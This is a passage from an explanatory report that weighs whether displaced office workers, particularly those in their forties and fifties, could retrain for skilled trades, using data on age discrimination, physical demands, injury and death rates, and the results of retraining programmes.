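An employer may reject a 52-year-old out of dislike for older workers, or because the firm would have fewer years to recover the cost of training. Economists call the second motive statistical discrimination, because the employer judges one person by a group average. The law bans rejecting someone for either reason. In its 1996 rule, the EEOC cited the Supreme Court's view that Congress passed the Act to stop decisions based on stereotypes about older people.

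Employers used the payback argument to oppose that rule, telling the EEOC that older apprentices were less likely to finish and would leave sooner, so some sponsors would close their programmes and recruit trained workers instead. The EEOC found little evidence for this. The only broad data on costs came from a 15-year-old study, and one employer submitted very high figures without explaining them. About half the states already banned age discrimination in apprenticeships, and no one showed that programmes there had suffered.

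Later evidence has weakened the claim about completion, since apprentices aged 25 to 54 are about as likely to stay as younger ones. The claim about years of work is partly right. Someone who starts at 52 and retires at 62 can give an employer only five years after a five-year apprenticeship, compared with 32 for someone who starts at 25. But few people spend their whole career with one contractor. If a share q of trained workers leaves the firm at the end of each year, and N years remain until retirement, the average time a worker stays after training is:

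Expected years = (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ) ÷ q

The table applies the formula to three leaving rates.

| Starting and retirement age | Years left after training | 5% leave a year | 15% leave a year | 25% leave a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 62 | 32 | 16.1 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 40 to 62 | 17 | 11.6 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 52 to 67 | 10 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 52 to 62 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

At a leaving rate of 15 percent, a 40-year-old stays with the firm almost as long as a 25-year-old, and the 52-year-old who retires at 62 stays just over half as long. The 5 percent column most favours the employers' argument, but it is probably unrealistic, because the official projections imply that about 8 percent of electricians leave the trade each year, and others change employer.

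The calculation also assumes that young and old workers leave at the same rate. Supporters of the 1996 rule said older workers stay longer, and Bureau of Labor Statistics figures appear to support them. In January 2024, the median worker aged 55 to 64 had been with the same employer for 9.6 years, compared with 2.7 years for those aged 25 to 34. But older workers have had more time to build up long service, so these figures are weak evidence of how long a newly hired 52-year-old would stay. Still, if the 52-year-old had a leaving rate of 5 percent and planned to work until 67, the firm could expect eight years of work, more than from a 25-year-old with a leaving rate of 15 percent.

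Employers also recover some of the cost of training before it ends. On the Wisconsin non-union scale, a fifth-year apprentice costs about $15,800 a year less than a journeyman on the median wage, and may do much of the same work. The Labor Department's 2025 proposal cites a survey in which employers earned a 44 percent return on apprenticeships. The figure is not broken down by age, so it doesn't show whether a late entrant would be as profitable. The department also reports that 90 percent of those who finish stay employed, though not necessarily with the firm that trained them.

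In union construction, no single firm bears the whole loss when an apprentice retires early. Contractors usually share the cost of training through a contribution for each hour worked, and in Washington, DC, apprentices move to a new contractor every year. But the contractors as a group still get fewer years of work from a 52-year-old, so a committee could have the same motive as a firm to prefer younger applicants.

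Small non-union firms that offer health insurance might also pay more for a late entrant than for a younger apprentice on the same wage. In most states, insurers can charge a small employer up to three times as much to cover a worker in their early sixties as one in their early twenties.

An employer who is short of workers has a reason not to discriminate by age, because turning away a capable 45-year-old means leaving a job unfilled. But a popular union programme with 20 applicants for each place could reject everyone over 40 and still fill the class with good candidates. If AI displaced millions of office workers and many of them applied, more programmes would have a surplus of good applicants, and contractors' need for staff would protect late entrants less.

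### Who takes on late entrants?

Some programmes clearly accept older people. About 230 people a year in the Washington study started a construction apprenticeship at 55 or over, and Brendan Hancock, the graduate training near Seattle, is 40. These cases don't show how many others tried to get in and failed.

The Labor Department encourages programmes to mix ages, and says in its fact sheet that workplaces where younger and older people learn together can benefit from their different skills and experience. A state government agency made a similar case in its comments on the EEOC's 1995 proposal, describing older workers as a resource that employers were neglecting. Neither offers evidence from building sites, but the argument is plausible for some kinds of work. For example, a contractor who repairs wiring in homes may value someone used to dealing with customers and keeping appointments.

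An older applicant can also explain, before an interviewer asks, how the firm would recoup the cost of training them. A 50-year-old who intends to work until 67 could give a firm up to 12 years of work after qualifying. A long record with previous employers makes that promise easier to believe, and months spent as a helper would be even better evidence.

### Do other countries make younger apprentices cheaper?

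In the United States, a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old on the same step of a programme's pay scale earn the same. In England, public policy makes younger apprentices cheaper to employ. Employers pay no national insurance, a payroll tax, on most wages of apprentices under 25. For a 30-year-old apprentice on £25,000, they would owe about £3,000 a year, though an allowance reduces this to zero for many small firms.

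The minimum wage widens the cost gap between older and younger apprentices after the first year. Under the rates for April 2026, employers can pay any first-year apprentice £8.00 an hour. In the second year, an 18-year-old can stay on that rate, but someone aged 21 or over must get at least £12.71. Over 1,950 paid hours, the older apprentice would cost almost £9,200 more. British law bans age discrimination against people of any age, but makes an exception for these wage bands.

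Even so, Huband-Thompson and Lillywhite found that just over half of new apprentices in England are 25 or older, so higher costs evidently don't keep adults out of the system as a whole. But many adult apprentices already worked for their employer when they started, often in offices or health care, so the employer knew them and had a job for them. A 45-year-old asking a building firm for a first job in the trade has neither advantage, and costs more than a school-leaver applying for the same place.

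## Can people used to desk work do the physical work, and for how long?

Most healthy office workers could probably learn the physical side of an electrician's or heating mechanic's job, even in their forties or fifties, but whether they could keep it up is less certain. Someone who starts a five-year apprenticeship at 50 has at most 12 years as a journeyman before turning 67, and German figures on disability suggest that a quarter or more of such people might have to stop early. The trades include some lighter jobs, but most of these require years on site or are office jobs.

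### How hard is the work?

For its Occupational Requirements Survey, the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks employers what each job demands of workers. The latest results, in *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2026), draw on about 50,600 job observations. BLS excludes self-employed workers, such as independent plumbers, from the survey.

The table compares the trades with office jobs or, where there is no good office figure, with all workers. The first row gives a share of the working day, and the others give the share of workers whose jobs have the requirement. The climbing figures come from an older Bureau of Labor Statistics article, and the outdoor figures come from the bureau's *32.9 percent of employees had regular outdoor exposure in 2022* (2023).

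| Requirement | Trades | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Time on one's feet or in low postures (2025) | Electricians 88.7%, carpenters 94.2% | Software developers 2.9% |
| Kneeling, crouching, crawling or stooping (2024–25) | Electricians over 99.5% | Business and finance 8.0% |
| Climbing ladders, ropes or scaffolds (2017) | Electricians 99.5%, plumbers 88.1%, heating and cooling mechanics 84.1% | All workers 18.7% |
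| Outdoor exposure (2022) | Roofers 100%, electricians 94.8%, plumbers 92.4% | All workers 32.9% |
| Heavy lifting or carrying (2025) | Plumbers 29.9% | All workers 6.2% |
| Freedom to take short breaks (2025) | Electricians 62.6% | Software developers over 95% |

An electrician spends about seven hours of an eight-hour day standing, walking, kneeling or crouching, while a software developer spends about 14 minutes. Long hours on one's feet are common outside the trades too. Waiters spend 98.6 percent of the day that way, so a displaced office worker who took a restaurant or shop job instead would also have to adjust.

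Kneeling and crouching are more distinctive of trade work. The office figure in the table, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Civilian workers*, covers accountants, personnel staff and similar workers. Office jobs vary, and 45 percent of computer support specialists sometimes have to get down to floor level, presumably to reach cables. The bureau's *Low postures* adds that electricians can sometimes choose their position when working on low wiring. Someone with a bad knee might stoop instead of kneeling, though that puts more strain on the back.

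The Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Strength levels* sorts jobs into five grades by how much workers lift and how often. Medium work includes lifting 26 to 50 pounds for up to a third of the day. Work is heavy if the load is 51 to 100 pounds, or if the worker handles 26 to 50 pounds for between one and two thirds of the day. About 87 percent of electricians' helpers do medium work, while 99 percent of accountants do sedentary work, which involves lifting no more than 10 pounds. BLS says electricians handle components of up to 50 pounds, which would be medium work if they did it for no more than a third of the day.

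The figure for plumbers could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction because the sample is small. Even so, heavy lifting is probably less common among plumbers than among ticket agents and travel clerks, whose figure is 60.8 percent, presumably because airline staff handle luggage. Trade work is tiring because it combines lifting with ladders, awkward positions and a long day on one's feet.

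Overhead work adds to the strain when electricians run cable across a ceiling or plumbers hang pipe. About 22 percent of all workers must reach overhead for between 2 percent and a third of the day, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. EC&M's *Study Reports Electrical Occupations on Strenuous List* reports that the Washington Post combined several such demands into a score and ranked electricians 13th and power-line workers 16th among the most physically demanding occupations. But electricians scored only 42 out of 100, so their high rank partly reflects how undemanding most other jobs are.

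Some of the official figures on working conditions are easy to misread. The count of outdoor workers includes people who only travel between sites without shelter, so many electricians in it spend most of the day indoors. Fewer than 0.5 percent of electricians work in "extreme heat", but that category excludes heat caused by the weather, such as the heat in a Texas attic in August. Heating mechanics may work in extreme temperatures and cramped spaces, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heating, Air Conditioning, and Refrigeration Mechanics and Installers*, and customers tend to call them when the weather is at its worst.

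Poor colour vision or a fear of heights rules some people out from the start. Electricians have to tell wires apart by colour, and about one man in 12 has trouble distinguishing red from green. Fear of heights is a serious problem in most trades and makes power-line work impossible. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 99.3 percent of power-line workers are exposed to heights, compared with 9.1 percent of all workers.

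### Can an office worker get used to it?

On average, people lose about a tenth of their aerobic capacity each decade from about the age of 30. If carrying tools upstairs takes 40 percent of a person's capacity at 30, it takes about half at 50. But capacity varies a great deal among people of the same age, and exercise has a large effect, so a 50-year-old who cycles to the office may cope better than a 30-year-old who drives.

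Good technique matters as well as strength. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body on workplace safety, publishes a formula for the most a healthy person should regularly lift with both hands:

Recommended limit in pounds = 51 × (10 ÷ H) × other factors

H is the horizontal distance in inches between the load and the ankles, with a minimum of 10. The other factors equal 1 in ideal conditions and fall if the worker twists, lifts from the floor, repeats the lift often or has a poor grip. NIOSH chose 51 pounds as a weight that at least three-quarters of women and nearly all men would find acceptable. A 50-pound component held close to the body is just within the limit. At 20 inches from the ankles, the limit is 25.5 pounds, and the same component weighs almost twice that. Beginners can learn to bring a load closer or ask for help, but a crew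 in a hurry may not encourage either.

Strength is a bigger concern for women, who hold most of the clerical jobs and typically have a little over half of men's upper-body strength. If strength kept most women from doing the work, far more women than men would drop out, but in the Washington study of construction apprentices, women's odds of cancelling their apprenticeships were only 11 percent higher than men's. The women who apply are probably stronger than average, so this result is encouraging for a woman who wants to try a trade but is much weaker evidence about office workers in general.

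Some union programmes require an agility test and a medical examination, which can identify people who are plainly unfit for the work but cannot show how a person's knees will feel after six months. Working as a helper for a few months would be a better test.

### How dangerous are the trades?

Death rates vary far more between trades than pay does. The table uses 2024 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*. Rates are per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers, so two people who each work half the usual hours count as one.

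| Occupation | Death rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Roofers | 48.7 | 104 |
| Helpers, construction trades | 35.8 | 18 |
| Power-line workers | 13.8 | 21 |
| Supervisors, construction and extraction | 12.8 | 105 |
| Carpenters | 7.5 | 89 |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | 6.9 | 47 |
| Heating and cooling mechanics | 6.7 | 33 |
| Electricians | 5.3 | 53 |
| All workers | 3.3 | 5,070 |
| Construction managers | 1.2 | 15 |

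If 2024 death rates held, about one in 1,100 electricians would die from an injury at work over the 17 years between starting at 50 and retiring at 67, compared with about one in 120 roofers. Roofing also pays less than the other main trades, so it is hard to recommend to anyone who has a choice.

The death rates for electricians, plumbers and heating mechanics are too close to rank. Each is based on a few dozen deaths, so the order could easily be different in another year. Falls, slips and trips caused 370 of the 1,032 deaths in construction and extraction, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). Contact with electricity killed 130 people across all occupations.

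Office work is much safer. Business and financial occupations had 28 deaths in 2024, or about 0.3 for every 100,000 jobs. But a laid-off office worker's next job may not be in an office. Delivery and truck drivers had a death rate of 25.7, nearly five times that of electricians, so a laid-off analyst who became a driver would face more danger than one who became an electrician.

Nonfatal injuries are much more common than fatal ones and harder to count. Construction employers recorded 2.3 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2023, compared with 2.4 in all private industry, according to the Bureau's employer survey. The rate in finance and insurance is well below one per 100. If the construction rate stayed at 2.3 a year, about one worker in three would have at least one recorded injury or illness in 17 years.

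Construction's injury rate looks low for an industry with so many deaths, partly because it includes office staff and partly because employers report the injuries themselves and miss some. Small contractors are especially likely to miss cases, and a worker who wants to stay on the crew may not mention a sore shoulder. Reported injuries have been falling across the economy, and in 2025 they were the lowest in more than 20 years, according to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026).

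### Are older beginners at more risk?

Beginners of any age get hurt more often. *Trial by fire* (2006), a study of workers in Ontario by Curtis Breslin and Peter Smith, compared compensation claims with time in the job. The claim rate was several times higher in the first month than after a year, and it fell with time in the job at every age. A 50-year-old who starts an apprenticeship is therefore at the riskiest stage of the job, which most colleagues of the same age passed long ago.

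The death rate for helpers supports the same conclusion, but it is based on only 18 deaths. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21 to 57. The group also includes roofers' helpers, so someone who wants to try trade work would be much safer assisting an electrician indoors than carrying shingles for a roofer.

Age seems to affect the severity of injuries more than their frequency. Natalie Schwatka, Lesley Butler and John Rosecrance examined about 107,000 claims by Colorado construction workers for *Age in relation to worker compensation costs in the construction industry* (2013). With each extra year of age, compensation for lost wages and lasting impairment rose by 3.5 percent per claim, and medical costs rose by 1.1 percent. At those rates, a 50-year-old would receive 2.4 times as much compensation per claim as a 25-year-old, but medical costs would be only about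 30 percent higher. The gap in time off work is probably smaller than the gap in compensation, because older workers usually earn more, which raises their compensation.

Strains and other damage to muscles, joints and tendons are the most relevant injuries for a late entrant, because they can build up gradually. *Work-related musculoskeletal disorders among construction workers in the United States from 1992 to 2014* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2017) reports that the rate of these disorders fell over the period, but the median absence grew from eight days to 13. The share of cases among workers aged 55 to 64 almost doubled. The workforce was ageing at the time, which would explain at least part of the increases in absence and in the share of older workers.

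A new apprentice can afford such an absence less than most, because it comes when pay is lowest and can delay the next rise.

### How long do tradespeople last?

Many electricians keep working well past 55. According to Basu's figures, about a fifth are over that age, not far below the share in the American workforce as a whole. The electricians' share would be much smaller if the work wore out nearly everyone by their late fifties.

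But that fifth excludes everyone who has left because of a bad back. Suppose 100 people start at 20 and 40 of them develop serious joint trouble by 55. If 30 of those 40 leave, only 10 of the 70 who remain have serious trouble, or 14 percent. A contractor looking around the site would underestimate how hard the job is on the body. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect.

Unlike these survivors, late entrants haven't put their knees through 30 years of kneeling, but they also haven't shown that their bodies can take the work, and they lack the habits that protect experienced workers. Studies of older construction workers cover almost only people who aged in the trade, so they don't show which of these differences matters more. In the Washington study, apprentices aged 55 and over were only slightly more likely to cancel their apprenticeships than otherwise similar young ones,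 though the study did not record their health.

Disability records avoid part of the problem because they include people who had to stop. In *Construction work and risk of occupational disability* (2005), Volker Arndt and colleagues followed 14,474 male construction workers in southern Germany. Over ten years, 2,247 of them, or 15.5 percent, received a disability pension, most often for disorders of the muscles, bones and joints. The rate was higher than in the German workforce as a whole.

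At the same yearly risk, 75 percent of people who started at 50 would reach 67 without a disability pension. But the men in the study were 25 to 59 when it began, and disability becomes more common with age. If the risk for people over 50 were twice the average, only 56 percent would reach 67 without one. These figures are rough, since German rules at the time also gave pensions to some people who could no longer do their own trade but could have done other work. The figures are therefore a poor guide to American benefit claims, but a fairly good one to how many people have to give up a trade.

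American rules are stricter. Social Security pays disability benefits only to people who can't do any substantial work, though it applies looser rules from age 50 to those with few skills they could use in other work. A former accountant with severe back problems may still be able to work at a desk, so he or she may not qualify even if no one is hiring accountants.

Stopping work early takes away a much larger share of a late entrant's career. Someone who starts at 37 and works until 67 has 25 years as a journeyman, while someone who starts at 50 has 12. If the alternative is a job paying $45,000 a year and full pay is the median electrician's wage, the younger starter comes out about $451,000 ahead by switching and the older one about $214,000, before discounting. If both have to stop at 60, they each lose seven years at full pay, which is 28 percent of the younger starter's journeyman years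 and 58 percent of the older one's.

The younger starter would also have had 18 years as a journeyman to move into lighter work before 60, compared with five for the older starter.

### Do better tools help?

Some of the strain is avoidable. Workers can use carts and hoists instead of carrying materials, and battery-powered crimpers instead of manual ones. Firms can also assemble pipework or wiring at bench height in a workshop and then deliver it to the site. These methods cut the most tiring steps, but a small firm that repairs old houses has less use for prefabrication than a contractor building a data centre.

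Electricians and pipefitters usually drill into ceilings by holding a heavy drill above their heads. David Rempel and colleagues developed a stand that holds the drill while the worker operates it from below. Construction workers rated early versions worse than the usual method, partly because setup took too long. Workers who used a redesigned stand, described in *A new method for overhead drilling* (2009), reported less fatigue in the shoulders, arms and back and rated their productivity about the same.

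That trial was short, and less fatigue doesn't prove that fewer people will need shoulder surgery 15 years later. Apprentices also have little say over equipment. A late entrant comparing employers could ask to see how a crew moves heavy materials, and would probably learn more from that than from the firm's safety policy.

### Can newcomers go straight to lighter work?

Tradespeople who want to lift less usually move into supervision, but that work is still physical and dangerous. In 2017, 84 percent of construction supervisors had to climb, the same share as heating mechanics. The supervisors' death rate in 2024 was more than twice that of electricians, though it includes supervisors in roofing, mining and other dangerous work, so an electrical foreman's risk is probably lower. Supervisory jobs are also limited. Only 13.4 percent of electricians supervise others, according to BLS, and a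 crew is unlikely to take orders from someone who qualified last year.

Building inspectors check other people's work and carry much less, but most still have to climb and go outdoors to reach it. Nearly 82 percent climbed as part of the job in 2017, and almost 95 percent worked outdoors at least some of the time in 2022. The Bureau's career guide lists five years or more of related experience as the typical requirement, so someone who started an apprenticeship at 50 could become an inspector at about 55 if the authority counted the training years, or about 60 if it didn't.

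Service electricians find faults and replace parts, usually handling less heavy material than they would in new construction. But BLS notes that wiring is often harder to reach in finished buildings, and reaching it can mean hours in a crawl space. Service electricians tend to work alone, so firms need people who can diagnose a fault without help, and a beginner would have to ride along with someone else first.

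Building controls work may suit some office workers better. Technicians install and program the sensors, thermostats and software that run a building's heating, lighting and alarms. A network engineer already understands part of this work, and the cables are light. Some states license low-voltage work separately. Washington State requires 4,000 hours of experience for its limited-energy licence, half of what a general electrician needs. Technicians still climb ladders and work above ceilings, and the narrower licence doesn't allow ordinary power wiring.

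Estimators, who work out what a project will cost, work mostly at a desk. They typically need a bachelor's degree to enter the job, according to the Bureau, so an accountant or a purchasing manager might get in without an apprenticeship. Construction managers also usually have degrees, and their death rate is below the national average. But contractors prefer people who know how long a job takes and what can go wrong. AI could also reduce the number of these office jobs, leaving newcomers to compete for them with ageing electricians who had planned to move indoors.

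## What has happened to displaced workers who retrained?

Many displaced workers earn less for years after a layoff, and retraining usually makes up only part of the loss. Training tied to a particular job, such as an apprenticeship, seems to work best. But most of the people studied had low incomes, and hardly any research has tracked professionals who moved into a trade. A former analyst who can get another office job at reasonable pay will often be better off taking it, unless AI is likely to eliminate that job within a few years.

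### How much do people lose after a layoff?

The best-known estimate of displaced workers' earnings losses comes from Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, when steel and other heavy industries were shedding workers. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) used official wage records to follow long-serving employees who left struggling firms. Their long-term losses averaged 25 percent a year. The same researchers later noted in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* that losses were larger around Pittsburgh and for people whose old industries were declining. This suggests that office workers could lose more if AI shrinks a whole occupation rather than one firm.

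Losses from the Great Recession were smaller but still lasting. Five years after losing their jobs, workers in Washington State earned 16 percent less than similar people who had kept theirs. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) attributes this mainly to lower hourly wages, which recovered slowly. Only 17 percent of the loss came from leaving an employer that paid unusually well.

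The latest official survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), covers 3.3 million people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1 percent had found work. Of those who went from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. Including people who had held their jobs for less time, 7.4 million workers lost jobs over the three years, or about 2.5 million a year. Losing 13 million office jobs over five years would roughly double that annual number.

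Economists at Goldman Sachs used surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans to study people whose occupations had shrunk because of technology. Over the ten years after a layoff, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. They also did worse than other displaced workers, often because they moved into more routine jobs.

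The size of the loss matters because it determines what the fallback job pays. Someone who earned $60,000 and lost 25 percent would make $45,000 in the fallback job. That worker would come out ahead in the sixth year by training as an electrician instead and then earning the median wage. Someone who earned $76,000 and lost the same percentage would make $57,000 in the fallback job, and would not come out ahead in the trade until the 16th year. If that worker lost 16 percent, as in Washington, the fallback job would pay nearly $64,000, more than the median electrician earns.

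### Does age or education predict who recovers?

Older displaced workers are less likely to find another job. In the 2026 survey, 72.9 percent of long-serving displaced workers aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64. Former managers and professionals (65.3 percent) were about as likely to be working again as people from construction and repair (67.4 percent). The Bureau of Labor Statistics found little difference between the main occupational groups, so there is no clear sign yet that office workers find it harder to get another job.

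The evidence is mixed on how much age affects pay losses. In Pennsylvania, losses depended only slightly on age, but that study covered workers with long service, so few were in their early twenties. Goldman found that younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over a decade as other workers displaced by technology.

A 45-year-old analyst in a big city has the advantages of a degree and a good location, but not of youth. The workers who recovered best in Goldman's data often moved into more analytical jobs, but that route may be less reliable now that AI can do much analytical work.

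Averages also hide large differences between similar people. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) examines German workers whose firms had closed. The typical worker lost three months' pay over five years, or about 5 percent, according to IZA World of Labor's *Job loss is not always a disaster—but for some, it is*. Nearly a quarter earned more than they would have if they had kept their jobs, while a small group lost so much that they raised the average loss.

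Age and education explained little of this variation. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2026) also found, in Swedish data, that earnings losses varied as much within groups of similar age and schooling as between them. After the same layoff, one 45-year-old could therefore have a good fallback job while a colleague of similar age and schooling has a poor one.

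Displaced German workers who lost little tended to change industry, occupation or region quickly. Those who lost most eventually made about as many changes, but later. This doesn't prove that moving sooner would have reduced their losses, since people with better offers can also move sooner. Still, a displaced worker has little to lose by looking for office jobs and applying for apprenticeships at the same time, especially as a union place can take a year to get.

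### Does retraining raise pay?

American job training has a disappointing record. Earlier randomised trials found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, according to the review in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026). More recent ten-year follow-ups of people in federally funded training also suggest little benefit.

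Community college courses had better results, including for older people. *The Impact of Community College Retraining on Older Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) studied people in Washington State who had lost jobs in the early 1990s. Those aged 35 or over were less likely to enrol than younger workers, but gained about as much when they did. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that a year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 7 percent for older men and about 10 percent for older women.

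These gains are useful but much smaller than the typical loss. If a layoff cut a man's pay from $76,000 to $57,000, an extra 7 percent would bring it to about $61,000, recovering roughly a fifth of the loss. A full academic year of training raised the average worker's earnings by about $800 a year, but most trained for about half that time, according to Brookings (2016).

More recent results are stronger. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares 108,215 periods of federally funded training with matched people who received only help with their job search. Each pair had left similar kinds of occupation in the same year and was matched as closely as possible on age, education, location and other characteristics. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI later earned about $1,470 more a quarter than their matches, at 2010 prices, a gain of about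 14 percent.

But Hyman and colleagues followed people for only nine months after training, and their main results cover only people who worked throughout the periods before and after it. Including people without steady work made little difference. A bigger worry is that the gains depended on a strong job market. In a revised version with data up to 2024, they put the gain at about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–24, when employers were short of staff. If AI put millions of people out of work at once, the $1,000 figure would probably be the better guide.

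The trainees also differed from typical professionals. The most common jobs among those most exposed to AI were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to an interview published by Harvard University (2025). Average pay before training was about $40,000 at 2010 prices, or around $60,000 today. The results are encouraging for clerical workers but weaker evidence of how a 45-year-old former analyst would fare. Hyman and colleagues call for more research on white-collar workers.

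Jacobs and Canedy are more pessimistic about the same federal system. Fewer than 5 percent of the about 23 million records they examined covered formal training. Most people got lighter help, such as career advice. Where the records included enough detail, 27 percent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry.

One study measured success by combining the change in a person's real pay with the change in how routine their work was. By this measure, 61 percent of people who trained ended up better off, compared with 58 percent of those who did not. Even that small advantage may not come from the training, because people who trained had earned about half as much as the others beforehand, which made it easier for them to improve on their old pay.

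Among people aged 20 to 24, 65 percent ended up better off, compared with 55 percent of those aged 45 to 49 and 50 percent of those aged 55 to 59. These figures include people who received no training, so they don't show that older people learn less from it. They are consistent with the Washington results if older workers have more trouble recovering from a layoff but benefit about as much from a course as younger workers do.

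Few of the people who trained seem to have entered the skilled trades. Truck driving was the most common new occupation, at 16.1 percent, followed by nursing jobs.

### Do programmes tied to a job work better?

The United States once had a large programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, that offered retraining, income support and help with moving to people who had lost jobs to imports. Some officials approved more claims than others, so approval was partly a matter of luck. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman used this variation, and records for about 300,000 workers, to estimate the effect of approval. He found that it raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, but that the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade.

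Most of these workers came from manufacturing, so the result is better evidence about long-serving employees starting again in mid-career than about office workers entering a trade. It also shows what help can achieve when people get it, but many never did, as the sociologist Monica Prasad explains in the Niskanen Center's *We know how to prepare for the AI shock*. Applicants had to prove that imports had caused their layoff, and the first payment often came months or years later. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be at least as hard as proving that imports did. The programme stopped taking new applications in 2022.

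The programme included wage insurance, which would have suited late entrants to a trade. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could get half the difference in pay for up to two years, within limits. Jacobs and Canedy cite evidence that this insurance got people back to work sooner and raised their total earnings. A similar payment could help apprentices through their lowest-paid years.

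Training for jobs in a specific industry has produced some of the largest gains. Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption*, republished by the research organisation MDRC, reports that earnings rose by 11 to 40 percent in trials of programmes such as WorkAdvance and Project QUEST. People who trained for health care jobs through Project QUEST earned over $5,000 a year more nine years after enrolling. These programmes work with employers that are hiring, and they usually screen applicants for motivation and basic skills.

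The trials assigned people at random, so their results are more reliable than comparisons between people who chose to train and people who didn't. But the participants were mostly low earners. A 40 percent rise takes someone from $20,000 to $28,000, while the former analyst may need to replace a salary of $76,000. The principle of training people for jobs that exist is more likely to apply to displaced office workers than the percentage gains are.

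Registered apprenticeships follow the same principle, because the apprentice already has the job. In the best-known American evaluation, Debbie Reed and colleagues at the research firm Mathematica studied apprentices in ten states in 2012. They estimated that taking part raised earnings by about $6,600 in the sixth year after enrolment, and that someone who finished would earn about $240,000 more over a career.

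Reed and colleagues compared apprentices who stayed for different lengths of time, without a randomly chosen comparison group, so some of the gain may reflect differences between people who finish and people who leave early. Their estimate also compares apprentices with people from similar backgrounds, most of whom could earn much less without an apprenticeship than an analyst could.

In the federal records, 71 percent of registered apprentices ended up better off on Jacobs and Canedy's measure, one of the highest rates for any kind of training. But only about 1,900 apprentices had records detailed enough to measure, and their work became no less routine on average. Prasad argues that apprenticeships suit older workers because they pay a wage during training. That is a good reason to prefer them to unpaid courses, but her article has no figures on how people in their forties fare.

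### How many office workers have moved into a trade?

No one seems to publish a yearly count of people who move from office jobs into the skilled trades, or data on their ages or changes in pay. Research on career changes prompted by AI is also scarce, as Yoder noted.

The Washington study of construction apprentices offers rough evidence. It included 2,084 graduates, about 200 of whom started each year, though the annual number is probably higher now because most started recently. The study doesn't give their previous jobs or pay, so it doesn't distinguish a former accountant from a graduate who had worked in a bike shop.

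A survey of more than 3,000 white-collar workers by the job site FlexJobs found that 62 percent would switch to a trade for better stability and pay, according to Fortune (2026). But most professionals would earn less for years after switching, which the survey question left out. Online searches for "trade school for adults" have more than doubled since early 2023, Quartz reports in a separate article, but the share of Americans working in skilled trades is roughly flat.

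Many people could still be changing careers even if the share stays flat. One-tenth of a percentage point of American employment is about 155,000 people, so even tens of thousands of moves a year would barely change the share. The government's displacement survey records people's old and new jobs. Researchers could use it to estimate how many former office workers are in construction, though the sample would include only a few of them.

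*These White-Collar Workers Actually Made the Switch to a Trade*, by Pohle and Chen, describes Nick Winters, a 27-year-old former software salesman in Cleveland who earned about $120,000 in his last year in the job. He passed the electricians' union exam in 2024, then waited more than a year for an apprenticeship. As a first-year apprentice, he earns less than half his old pay. He expects to earn more than $100,000 eventually and doesn't miss the office, but if he could have kept his sales job, he may never recover the income he gave up by leaving.

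Candace Robinson, 48, the only person over 40 in the same article, chose health care after watching a bank lay off colleagues as they approached 50. She took a 22-month course in heart ultrasound and now earns about what she did at the bank. Her husband worked for the college, so she paid no tuition, an advantage few people have. Neither she nor Winters had lost a job, so they had time to save and plan.

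### Would a nearby occupation be better?

The main alternative to starting again in a trade is a job that uses a worker's existing knowledge, such as estimating or scheduling building work. That would avoid several years on apprentice pay and the risk of dropping out.

*Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany, 2026) used the LinkedIn profiles of about 2.4 million American workers to measure their skills before generative AI spread and track their career moves from 2023 to 2025. Workers whose skills covered more fields were more likely to move into occupations less exposed to AI than equally specialised workers whose skills covered fewer. An accountant who also understands building contracts would have this broader kind of skill set. The study can't show that learning a second field causes such moves, and people may leave skills off their profiles or exaggerate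 them.

In the federal training data, trainees who aimed for occupations highly exposed to AI gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than AI-exposed trainees as a whole. They still did better than people who had only looked for work, so training for a similar office job can be worthwhile. Trainees who moved away from AI-exposed work gained more.

Some office jobs in construction pay well. In May 2024, the median cost estimator earned about $77,000 and the median construction manager about $107,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Newcomers can expect to earn less, since these figures include people with decades in the industry. Openings are also limited. The Bureau projected about 17,000 a year for estimators and 47,000 for construction managers over the decade to 2034. If displaced workers filled a quarter of these openings for five years, about 80,000 would have jobs,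 fewer than one in 150 of the 13 million in the narrow count.

### How exposed are construction's office jobs to AI?

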